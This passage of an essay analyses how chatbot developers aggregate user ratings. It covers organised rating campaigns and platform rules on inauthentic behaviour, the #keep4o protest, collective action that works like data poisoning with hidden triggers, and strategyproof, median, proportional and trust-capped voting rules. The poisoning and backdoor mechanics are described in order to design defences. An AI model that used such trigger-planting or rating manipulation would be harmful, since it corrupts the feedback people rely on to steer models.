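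Finally, the chatbot is the company's own product. Coyne thinks companies have an interest in their reputation, and perhaps in what they say through their models, which gives them a strong claim to decide matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. He would have raters supply factual evidence on medication doses and evidence about community standards on offensive language. He would give raters authority only over political controversies, including whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the winner is a matter of fact but thinks refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. One danger of giving raters this authority is that a representative panel could vote to withhold a fact.

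A company's interest in its product can also conflict with the interests of the people who use it. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a business customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want. A company that runs its own chatbot faces the same temptation. Users can switch to a competitor, but Chalkidis found that all six model families had the same three broad aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Companies may interpret these aims differently, so their chatbots may not share the same values, but the overlap suggests that switching may offer less choice than the number of companies implies.

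### Who designs the button?

Even a developer that keeps every rating decides what to ask the raters. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had some crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer and others choose the more harmful one, so that the model could learn to avoid harm. A reward model trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. Anthropic could therefore have taken the chatbot in opposite directions by using only one question or the other, without removing any raters. It also chose how to mix the two datasets.

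The answer options given to annotators also matter. OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark answers of similar quality as ties, then left those ties out of training. The research project on long reports made each annotator pick a winner. Anthropic let workers say how strongly they preferred an answer, discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences, and counted the rest equally.

Anthropic's seemingly technical rule could reverse a decision without anyone classifying users as unreliable. In the college chatbot example, if the 900 users with a slight preference against mentioning the Pell Grant all chose the weakest setting, the rule would delete their ratings and leave the other 100 users to decide alone. If a third of the 900 chose a stronger setting, the vote would be 300 to 100 and the chatbot would leave the grant out.

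People's opinions may depend partly on how the developer asks for them. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. Raters may therefore form some preferences while answering and hold them only loosely. Suggested remedies include asking raters how confident they are, or having them state their criteria before they choose. These might produce more considered ratings, but they would also give the developer more design decisions to make.

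Developers still exercise judgment when they leave user feedback unfiltered. A company could keep every thumbs-down in its data but set the weight on user feedback, $\lambda$, so low that the ratings changed almost nothing.

Coyne argues that raters can have real authority even though the designers set up the whole process, because an organisation can create a role and then stay at arm's length from it, as governments do with independent agencies. A chatbot developer could do something similar by publishing its question, its filter and its counting rule before it collects any ratings, and then accepting the result. Designers who revise the filter each time users disagree with them are still making the decision themselves.

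## When is an organised campaign manipulation?

A developer that publishes its filter has to say which campaigns the filter will remove. It can't ban ratings just because people organised them, since petitions, boycotts and strikes are organised too, and people with little influence often have no other way to be heard. It also can't identify manipulation from the ratings alone, because a hostile group can copy an honest one, so it needs a rule about what people may do together.

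Consider three invented campaigns, in which every participant is a real person with one account:

- **A troll raid.** Users of a message board press thumbs-up whenever a chatbot insults somebody, because they think an abusive chatbot would be funny.
- **A disability group.** A charity emails its members and asks them to press thumbs-down on answers that demean disabled people.
- **Paid praise.** A home-care agency secretly pays 200 customers to press thumbs-up on answers that recommend it.

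Most people would want a developer to ignore the first and third campaigns and listen to the second. The table shows which campaigns would count as manipulation under each of five possible tests.

| Test | Troll raid | Disability group | Paid praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | No | No | No |
| One person using many accounts | No | No | No |
| Insincere ratings | Mostly | No | Often |
| Harmful content | Yes | No | No |
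| Hidden sponsorship | No | No | Yes |

The first two tests are the easiest to enforce, but they miss all three campaigns. They would catch cruder versions, such as one troll using 200 accounts to pose as 200 people. The identity test needs care because not every pseudonym misleads the developer. A member of the disability group may use one to hide her illness from her employer without misleading anyone about how many people object, whereas a troll who pretends to be disabled does mislead the developer.

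Insincerity comes closest to explaining what is wrong with the two bad campaigns, since a rating is supposed to report what the rater thinks of an answer. But developers can't observe whether a rating is sincere. Some trolls do enjoy the insults, and some of the agency's customers would have praised it without a reward. Some of the charity's members may not mind a particular phrase but mark it down out of solidarity. Others might prompt the chatbot to say something demeaning so that they can object, much as the attacker simulated by Hilel and colleagues prompted false statements in order to approve them. These members' ratings would be sincere, but would make the chatbot seem to demean people more often than it does. The charity could avoid this by asking members to rate only answers they get in ordinary use.

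The harm test stops the trolls whether or not they are sincere. But it depends on what people want, not how they pursue it, so a developer that found the charity oversensitive could call its campaign harmful too. A developer may reasonably decide that no number of votes will make its chatbot abusive, but it should state this as a limit on the chatbot rather than accuse sincere voters of cheating.

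Only the sponsorship test reliably catches the agency. The problem is that the developer mistakes 200 purchased ratings for 200 independent opinions. Payment alone isn't a problem, since developers also pay annotators. Similar commercial campaigns already exist on social media. OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts connected to a Philippine marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc, that had generated short political comments in bulk for accounts on TikTok and Facebook.

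Every test except harm depends on whether a campaign misleads the developer about how many people hold an opinion, whether they really hold it, or who paid them to express it. Such deception seems the best definition of manipulation, although a developer will often lack the evidence to apply it.

### Facebook's "coordinated inauthentic behavior"

Social networks faced this problem before chatbot developers did. The researcher Camille François divides disinformation into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. She observes that public debate in the United States has focused on actors, governments on content, and technology companies on policing behaviour.

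Facebook's main category for manipulation by organised campaigns is "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report October 2020* (2020) defines inauthentic behaviour as an effort to mislead people or Facebook about, for example, how popular something is or who is behind it. To fall into the coordinated category, a campaign must also have fake accounts at the centre of the deception. Facebook says it bases all these decisions on behaviour, not on what people post.

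A company that judges conduct can act against a campaign without ruling on its opinions. Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) describes action against a network that praised the US military and criticised Iran, China and Russia. The network posted in Arabic, Farsi and Russian, but mostly during American business hours. OpenAI applies a similar principle when it bans people for using ChatGPT in covert campaigns. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), accounts that probably originated in China posed as Americans from various backgrounds and criticised data centres. OpenAI called the wider argument about AI policy a "legitimate debate". The company has an interest in that debate because it depends on data centres, but a rule against false identities at least protects real Americans who make the same complaint.

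Critics reply that a company still has to decide what counts as coordinated and inauthentic. In 2020, Facebook and Twitter acted against accounts associated with Turning Point Action, a conservative group whose supporters had posted similar messages in a coordinated effort. McGregor pointed out in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* (2020) that campaigns had organised their supporters online before. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes her as calling this "a routine campaign practice". The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), says that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree" and that defining them is far from value-free.

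Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) says that the company acts on inauthentic behaviour only under specific protocols, which it approves through its own internal process. The definition has also changed. An earlier version, shown in the change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, required a coordinated operation to aim mainly at manipulating public debate. The current version drops that condition and no longer lists deception about the popularity of content. That would be a serious omission for a chatbot developer, because a rating campaign produces false popularity.

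A rule about fake accounts also misses real people who cause harm together. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that Facebook recognised this gap after the "Stop the Steal" campaign that followed the 2020 American election, and began acting against some harmful networks of authentic accounts. This required it to judge harm as well as deception. A chatbot developer that copied Facebook's original rule would miss both the troll raid and the paid praise, because both involve real people using real accounts.

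Giglietto's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* summarises a 2025 argument by Hurcombe that Meta's label shifts responsibility from the platform's own design onto outsiders. A chatbot developer could similarly blame an organised campaign for a bad update when the real mistake was giving user feedback too much weight.

Publishing evidence makes such discretion easier to check. François and douek note that social networks regularly report their action against influence operations and share some of the underlying data with outsiders (*The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*). Chatbot companies publish nothing comparable about the ratings they discard.

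### How small can a successful group be?

Computer scientists study organised users under the name algorithmic collective action. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, imagine a company that trains a classifier on data from many people, a fraction $\alpha$ of whom agree to change their data in the same way. If $P_0$ is the distribution of ordinary data and $P^*$ is the distribution of the group's altered data, the company trains on the mixture

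$$P=\alpha P^*+(1-\alpha)P_0.$$

The group adds a signal to its data, such as an unusual symbol in a document, and attaches the label it wants the classifier to learn. Its success $S$ is the probability that the trained classifier gives this label to an ordinary item once someone adds the signal. For a classifier that always picks the likeliest label in its training data, Hardt and colleagues prove that

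$$S(\alpha)\ge 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. The other term, $\Delta$, is the largest margin by which ordinary data with the signal favours some other label. Rearranging the formula gives the critical mass, the smallest group that can reach a target success rate $S^*$:

$$\alpha^*\le\frac{\Delta\xi}{1-S^*+\Delta\xi}.$$

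Suppose the charity wants a reward model to learn that people dislike one demeaning kind of answer. One in 1,000 ordinary ratings concerns such an answer, and 60 per cent of those are thumbs-up and 40 per cent thumbs-down, so $\Delta=0.2$. The charity would need to supply at most 0.2 per cent of all ratings to succeed 90 per cent of the time. If a tenth of ordinary ratings concerned such answers, it might need up to about 17 per cent.

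On a rare subject, the number of people a campaign needs depends mainly on how many ordinary ratings concern it. This fits what Hilel and colleagues found with planted headlines.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a language model on 25,000 of them to predict up to ten computing skills for each person. In one strategy, the simulated group inserted a small dash after every 20 words in its résumés and changed their skill labels to the one it wanted. The group could control the model's predictions with fewer than 125 résumés, or less than 0.5 per cent of the training data.

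In the other strategy, the group left the labels alone and added the dash only to résumés that already had the target skill. It had to alter about a tenth of those résumés, or 1 to 5 per cent of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. This reliably made the model include the skill among its predictions but not rank it first. A group that won't submit false labels may therefore need many more members than one that will.

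The formula is the same for the charity, the trolls and the agency. It includes the group's size, the rarity of its subject and the strength of the opposing data, but not whether its members are honest or its cause is good. Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial", because members are legitimately pursuing their own interests, but acknowledge that it is technically close to data poisoning. A hidden dash that makes a model give a chosen answer works much like a backdoor, a secret trigger that an attacker plants. A defence based only on how a group's data affects the model would therefore stop protests as well as attacks.

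The two differ more in how hard they are to organise. Suppose joining costs a person $c$, and someone who stays out still gets a share $\gamma$ of the benefit. Hardt and colleagues show that joining is in a person's own interest only if

$$S(\alpha)>\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $c$ is 0.05 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, joining is worthwhile only if the campaign already succeeds more than half the time. If $\gamma$ is 0.96, the threshold exceeds 1 and joining is never worthwhile. With a shared chatbot, disabled people who ignore the charity's email benefit almost as much as those who act on it, so $\gamma$ is close to 1. The agency avoids this problem by paying its raters, and trolls take part for fun. This simple model leaves out solidarity, which also motivates real people, but honest campaigns still find it harder to recruit than the small critical mass suggests. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) also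 lists free-riding among the problems that later studies have highlighted.

Researchers have since applied the idea elsewhere. *Performative Prediction* (2023) cites work on how drivers could raise prices on ride-hailing platforms and how listeners could get underrepresented artists more exposure on music services. Groups can also interfere with one another. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on text classification and recommendations in which, in some cases, a group that was almost 100 per cent effective alone fell to nearly 25 per cent when a second group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on success that each group can calculate even if it knows only part of what the others are doing. The framework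 is about classifiers, so it doesn't directly predict how rival campaigns would affect a chatbot tuned on ratings.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

ChatGPT users have already run a large public campaign, though they used posts and petitions instead of ratings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* record that GPT-5 became the default model on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 12 August, OpenAI restored the model for all paid users. Three days later, it made GPT-5's default personality warmer, saying that users had found it too reserved.

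The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, though some business and education customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any removal. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking that promise, since most users got 15 days' notice.

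Two studies describe what the campaigners wanted. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that explicitly complained of losing a choice were about twice as likely as the rest to use the language of rights (31 per cent against 15 per cent).

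Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Of those that made a demand, 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 per cent asked to keep the model. Another 13 per cent objected to stigma, including users being described as addicted and their posts being dismissed as spam or the work of fake accounts. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts and has not yet checked how reliably it identified demands, so these shares are provisional.

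By the tests above, the campaign looks like protest rather than manipulation. It had a public hashtag and stated demands, and many participants described their own use of the model in detail. But neither study checked whether the accounts were genuine, and Lai's sample deliberately included automated accounts.

The campaigners were genuine, but that didn't make them representative. The posts Wu studied came from only 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each, and those Lai studied came from 381. A Change.org page, *4o*, lists 23,689 supporters. OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, or about 30,000 for each supporter. OpenAI said the feedback that led it to restore GPT-4o came from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who subscribe to two of its paid plans.

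OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't say how many people that was. If OpenAI had 700 million users, it would be 700,000 people, more than 100 times the number of accounts in Wu's study. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paid users. If 5 per cent of users paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those with access. Wu also notes that from September 2025 OpenAI could switch sensitive conversations to another model even when the user had selected GPT-4o, which may have driven some people away.

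A count of users also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to them. One petition supporter with a spinal cord injury wrote that GPT-4o had helped her return to writing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes another user who called it "a vital accessibility aid". These are individual accounts, but they describe the sort of strong minority need that a figure of 0.1 per cent doesn't show.

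The model may also have shaped what its supporters wanted. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal. Such influence could be a reason to retire a model, especially if it encourages unhealthy dependence. But it wouldn't make the users' protest dishonest, and a developer could use the same argument to dismiss almost anyone who likes its product.

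The campaign affected people who had taken no part in it. Bringing back GPT-4o as an option changed little for users who preferred GPT-5, but making GPT-5 warmer changed the default for everyone. To learn whether most users wanted that change, OpenAI would have had to ask a random sample of them, including those who had never posted about either model.

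## Can the counting rule limit any one rater's influence?

A developer that can't tell a campaign from a sincere minority could keep everyone's ratings and limit what any one person can achieve with them. The most ambitious way is to use a strategyproof rule, under which no rater can gain by misreporting a preference. Such a rule would also remove a reason for secrecy. Facebook hid the details of its trust scores so that people couldn't game them, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand how their ratings are combined. A developer could publish a strategyproof rule in full, because knowing it wouldn't help anyone cheat.

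Even a perfect rule of this kind would leave two problems. It deals only with a person using one account, not someone with 200. It also does nothing about a troll who sincerely wants an abusive chatbot, since that troll can pursue this goal by rating honestly.

### How one rater can mislead the rest

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, imagine $k$ raters who each compare $n$ pairs of answers. The developer knows who made each choice. It describes every answer $a$ by $d$ numbers, $\phi(a)$, which measure features such as length or candour, and rater $i$ values the answer at

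$$r_i(a)=\theta_i\cdot\phi(a),$$

where $\theta_i$ lists how much that rater cares about each feature. Honest raters choose the answer they prefer more consistently when they prefer it strongly, so the developer can estimate $\theta_i$ from their choices. A strategic rater chooses as someone with a different $\theta_i$ would. The developer wants the chatbot that gives raters the highest average benefit.

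One of their examples fits the care-home question. Suppose the woman and her father are the only raters, and each values consideration for their own needs. The chatbot can give a balanced answer or one that focuses on hers.

| | Balanced answer | Answer focused on her |
|---|---|---|
| Her benefit | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Her father's benefit | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if she pretends to dislike consideration for him | 0.5 | 0.75 |

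If both rate honestly, the balanced answer wins. If she rates as though any consideration for her father were a drawback, the balanced answer appears worthless to her, and the other answer wins. Her real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while her father's falls from 0.5 to zero.

A rater can do far more damage by lying about something hardly anyone cares about. Suppose a useful answer gives 100 raters a benefit of 0.01 each, a total of 1. A useless answer with bullet points benefits only one further rater, by 0.001. If that rater claims a benefit just above 1 from the bullet points, the useless answer wins and the total benefit falls by 99.9 per cent. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that one strategic rater can make an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad.

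The bullet-point example depends on the liar claiming to care as much as the other 100 raters combined. A developer could prevent that by rescaling everyone's preferences to the same overall strength. But the woman's lie would still work after rescaling, because she gains by misrepresenting what she cares about, not just how much she cares.

### The price of a rule that nobody can game

Voting theorists have known since the 1970s that honest voting is hard to guarantee. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules that pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

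Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof training method would contain a voting rule of this kind. They treat each option in an election as an answer and each voter as a rater, and the option that matches the trained chatbot's answer wins. If raters couldn't gain by lying, neither could voters, so the theorem applies.

A dictatorship can be very wasteful. Suppose 100 raters each get a benefit of nearly 1 from the same answer, but one of them, the dictator, gets a benefit of 1 from another answer that is worthless to the other 99. The chatbot gives the dictator's favourite, so the total benefit is 1 when it could have been nearly 100.

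Choosing the dictator at random doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each of the 100 raters has a different favourite, which nobody else likes, and all of them like the same compromise almost as much. The compromise loses whoever the developer draws. Gibbard later proved that the only other thing a random strategyproof rule can use is a vote between two answers fixed in advance. Such a vote rarely helps if there are many possible compromises, because the fixed pair probably won't include the right one.

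If $W(\hat\pi)$ is the average benefit from the chatbot that a strategyproof method produces, and $W(\pi^*)$ is the best average possible, then in the worst case

$$\frac{W(\hat\pi)}{W(\pi^*)}\le\frac1k.$$

With 1,000 raters, a strategyproof method may therefore achieve only a thousandth of the possible benefit in the worst case, however many ratings each person gives. It would do much better if the raters mostly agreed. But a developer that wants to guarantee that no rater can gain by lying, whatever the raters' preferences, has to accept this risk.

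### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues escape the bound by assuming that the chatbot can set the average level of each feature independently, so that the possible combinations form a box. In the woman's example, the options didn't form a box because the chatbot could show her more consideration only by showing her father less. This trade-off is why lying about his feature helped her with her own.

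Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's preferences, $\theta_i$, from that person's choices.
2. Draw a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights, allowing for every value within those margins.
4. Choose the chatbot that does best under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

Using the median instead of the average limits what a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five raters put weights of −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on candour. The average is −0.16 and the median is −0.2, so both rules would make the chatbot less candid. If the last rater claims a weight of 5, the average rises to 0.78 and the chatbot becomes more candid, but the median stays at −0.2. The rater could move the median only by claiming to want less candour, which would push the result further from what they want. In a box, each feature depends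 only on whether its median is positive or negative, so a rater can't gain on one feature by lying about another.

Under these assumptions, the method is exactly strategyproof if the preferences raters report are known exactly. In practice they must be estimated from raters' choices, and estimation errors can push a median across zero, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. The possible gain from lying is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided each rater's comparisons cover all the features well. Four times as many ratings per person would halve this gain.

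Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the benefit lost by using the method. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of poorly chosen comparisons, the loss is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+k\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

The first term falls as more raters take part, but the second rises unless each rater also gives more ratings. If the number of raters doubles, each must give four times as many ratings to keep the second term constant. A developer might get that from a panel of annotators, but not from millions of users who each rate an answer or two.

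The first term also depends on the median approaching the average in a large group. That is reasonable if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not if a minority feels much more strongly than everyone else. In the Pell Grant example, the average score for leaving out the grant is −0.11, so the chatbot should mention it, but the median is +0.1, which favors leaving it out. Adding more users in the same proportions doesn't close that gap. The median protects a minority from individual liars, but it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority's members feel.

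The box assumption is also hard to meet, because a chatbot can't always make an answer both shorter and more thorough, and a daughter's interests can conflict with her father's. An attacker with many accounts could still win a close vote. If honest raters split 520 to 480 on whether they want more candour, 41 fake accounts are enough to reverse the result.

### Giving each rater a share of the answers

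Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from a different simplification. The computer scientist Ariel Procaccia is one of the team. They assume that the developer already knows the preferences people report, and consider how to combine them. As in the earlier work, a person's benefit is a weighted sum of features. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in features between the two possible answers to question $z$, and let $p_z$ be the probability that the model gives the first one. They summarise the whole model by its impact,

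$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\right],$$

and person $i$'s benefit, compared with choosing answers by coin toss, is $\theta_i\cdot\psi$. Two models with the same impact are equally good for everybody, even if they are built differently.

In this setting they prove that a developer can get honest reports by settling each question with a separate vote. Raters say which answer they prefer but not how strongly, and extra support for an answer can never make it less likely. One such rule picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that person would choose. Economists call this a random dictatorship, although every rater has some influence. The developer doesn't need to run a lottery, because a single model can match the lottery's average effect exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

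For the college chatbot, a random dictatorship would mention the grant 10 per cent of the time. A majority vote would never mention it, so the hundred applicants gain something. But the random dictatorship gives the average user 0.044 less benefit than a coin toss, while always mentioning the grant would give 0.055 more. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the relative loss can be arbitrarily large when a small group with strong preferences faces a large group with weak ones. They did not find this pattern in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In those datasets, the strategyproof rule lost only a limited part of the possible benefit.

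A worse drawback of giving everyone a share is that raters who want something harmful get one too. If 1 per cent of raters are trolls who always choose the abusive answer, the chatbot gives that answer 1 per cent of the time. A developer would need a separate limit on abuse, regardless of the vote. An attacker could also gain a larger share by using more accounts.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary preference tuning on anonymous choices has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each question, if the training questions match those people ask later. Such tuning is therefore strategyproof when raters always choose the answer they prefer. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that existing methods reward lying, but they tested different methods, which estimate how strongly each person feels and then maximize the total or the minimum across people.

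But real raters don't always choose the answer they prefer, especially when the preference is slight. A rater who always did would shift the model further toward their preference, so raters can gain influence by exaggerating, even in ordinary tuning.

The guarantee for random dictatorship holds only if the developer fixes each rater's share before seeing that person's ratings, which rules out many trust-weighting schemes. If the developer gives more weight to raters who agree with others, people can gain by agreeing on questions they don't care about and using the extra weight on questions they do.

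Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, also aim for proportional shares, but they need neither names nor group labels. For each answer $y_i$, they find the rival that does best against it and let $u_i$ be the share of raters who still prefer $y_i$. No more than $u_i$ of the raters can have $y_i$ as their favourite. The chatbot then gives each answer with probability

$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

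With two answers, this reproduces the 90–10 split on the Pell Grant. With more than two, the match is only approximate, because comparing answers in pairs doesn't reveal everyone's favourite.

This rule isn't strategyproof, but it limits what a group can gain by lying together. If a group makes up a share $w$ of raters, the chatbot gives its favourite answer with probability at most

$$\frac{u}{u+1-w},$$

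where $u$ is the value of $u_i$ for that answer. For a group of 1 per cent whose favourite has a $u$ of 5 per cent, the limit is just under 5 per cent. The guarantee that covers every case is much looser, at $(1+w)/2$, or 50.5 per cent for the same group.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When a group lied, a standard RLHF system became 6 percentage points more likely, on average, to recommend the group's favourite. With a version of the new rule that leaned slightly towards popular films, the gain was below 0.1 points. However, people preferred the purely proportional system's choice to a random film only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the standard system's choice.

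### Protecting the people who do worst

Proportional shares do little for a small group with a lot at stake. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead trains a model to maximise the benefit to the worst-off group, as egalitarian theories of social choice recommend. The Pell Grant would pass easily under this rule, because the hundred applicants have far more to lose than the other users.

But the rule pays no attention to the size of a group, or to whether the group exists. Suppose an attacker opens enough accounts to make up 1 per cent of raters and invents a community with its own needs. The developer has two policies to choose from:

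| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the 99 per cent | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reported benefit to the invented 1 per cent | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Worst-off group | 0 | 0.5 |

Averaging selects Policy A, but a max-min rule selects Policy B, which gives every real person half the benefit they would get from Policy A. The result would be the same if the invented group had only one member, as long as the developer counted it as a group.

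Real raters can exploit the rule as well, by pretending to be worse off than they are. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which one rater gets a benefit of 0.5 from the first answer and 0.75 from the second. The rule picks the first answer because it is better for the other rater, who benefits least. If the rater who prefers the second answer pretends to get nothing from the first, the rule switches to the second.

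A developer could reduce the damage by guaranteeing each group a fixed minimum benefit instead of maximising the minimum. To guarantee 0.2, for example, it could use Policy A 60 per cent of the time and Policy B 40 per cent, which gives the 99 per cent an average of 0.8. The invented group then reduces their benefit by a fifth instead of half. But a real minority with the same needs would also get 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the developer has to decide how much protection is worth the risk of manipulation.

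Wojtowicz and colleagues work out the general version of this rule, in which the developer maximises the weighted average benefit while keeping each person $i$ above a floor $b_i$. This gives the same result as an ordinary weighted average in which person $i$'s weight rises from $w_i$ to $w_i+\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is zero unless that person would otherwise fall below their floor. They tried the rule on the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers. Under averaging, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship, some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen answers at random. Floors prevented this, but the average benefit fell as the floors rose.

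Most of that loss to everybody else came from a small number of people whose floors forced the model to change. They may have had unusual needs, but a rater who wanted extra weight could imitate them by reporting extreme preferences.

The first version of the work included an opposite safeguard, which limits how much the rest of the population may lose by accommodating any one person and reduces the weight of anyone who exceeds that limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the floor as a way to find who is being harmed and the limit as a way to find who is causing harm. In the Pell Grant example, these are the same people. The hundred applicants would be badly harmed without the grant, but the other 900 people lose a total of 90 points when the applicants are included. A group version of the floor would raise the applicants' weight, while a group version of the limit could lower it. In the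 first version of the work, the team also judged that misreporting was not yet a major problem for chatbots, but expected it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

### Limited votes for unverified users

None of these rules can count people correctly if one person can use hundreds of accounts, even if each account's total weight is capped. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely, caps the combined votes of everyone it can't verify.

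*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that has combined more than 190,000 comparisons from over 10,000 active users. A user with an email address that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as one from the World Health Organization, starts with a trust score of 1. Other users gain trust when trusted users vouch for them. A fully trusted user's first vouch is worth about 0.13, and no score can exceed 1.

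Unverified users can still vote, but they share a limited budget. If the users who rated a video have a combined trust of $T$, the extra voting power that Tournesol may give to people with too little trust is

$$2+0.1\,T.$$

If 40 fully trusted people have rated a video, the budget is 6 votes. Ten untrusted people would get 0.6 of a vote each, and 1,000 would get 0.006 each. Opening more accounts gives an attacker a larger share of the budget but doesn't increase the budget.

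Suppose a chatbot developer copied this rule, and the home-care agency used 200 fake accounts to approve its false claim about a small competitor after 20 honest people had marked the claim down. Under equal counting, the claim's approval was 0.91. If the 20 honest raters are all verified, the fake accounts share a budget of 4 votes, and approval falls to $4/24$, or 0.17. But if the honest raters are unverified too, all 220 accounts share the same budget equally, and approval is 0.91 again.

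Tournesol has a second defence for such cases. Every video starts from a neutral score, and each full vote can move the score only a little. I estimate from its published settings that unverified users with a combined weight of two full votes could move a video's score by no more than about 20 points on a scale from −100 to 100. That would weaken an attack on an obscure subject, but also an honest warning from a few unverified people.

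Tournesol's limits most affect people who have neither an institutional email address nor well-connected friends. Low-income students who open an account in the autumn to ask about college would probably start with no trust. Tournesol also gives private ratings half the weight of public ones, because outsiders can't check them. Hoang and colleagues recognise that people may need privacy when they approve of content that criticises a government, so the lower weight affects some of the raters with the best reasons to keep their ratings private.

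An attacker can still try to earn trust or buy it. If a fully trusted user turns malicious and vouches for fake accounts, which vouch for others in turn, the total trust these accounts gain can't exceed 4. That limits the damage from one corrupt user but not from many. The system also doesn't stop the home-care agency from paying verified people to praise it. In simulations, Hoang and colleagues found that strict limits made scores less accurate than looser ones did when most users were trustworthy.

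Limits on raters also don't prevent someone from manipulating the list of answers. Standard reward models rank answers by how often they beat the others on average, so adding near-copies of one answer can change which of two others ranks higher. Suppose 60 of 100 honest raters prefer answer B to answer A. Against a third answer, C, A wins 70 votes and B wins 60. B leads with an average of 60 votes to A's 55. If somebody adds two near-copies of C, A's average rises to 62.5 while B's stays at 60, so A takes the lead without any rater changing their mind.

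Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard training has this weakness, and they propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In a small test in which language models wrote and judged the answers, near-copies affected their method much less than the standard one. Users who write their own prompts can influence which answers a developer collects, so the developer would need this protection as well as limits on accounts.

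### Comparing raters with their own group

The rules so far limit a rater's influence without judging whether the person is careful. *NUTMEG* estimates how careful each rater is by comparing them with others of the same background instead of with everyone. It assumes each group $k$ has one true answer, $T_{ik}$, to each question $i$. Rater $j$ gives their group's answer with probability $\theta_j$, and otherwise follows a personal habit, such as always clicking "safe". The method estimates the groups' answers and the raters' reliability together, much as Dawid and Skene's procedure does with a single true answer for everyone.

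In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them from a minority, the method's reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for a standard alternative. The method also recovered most of the minority's answers even when the two groups often disagreed, with little loss of accuracy for the majority.

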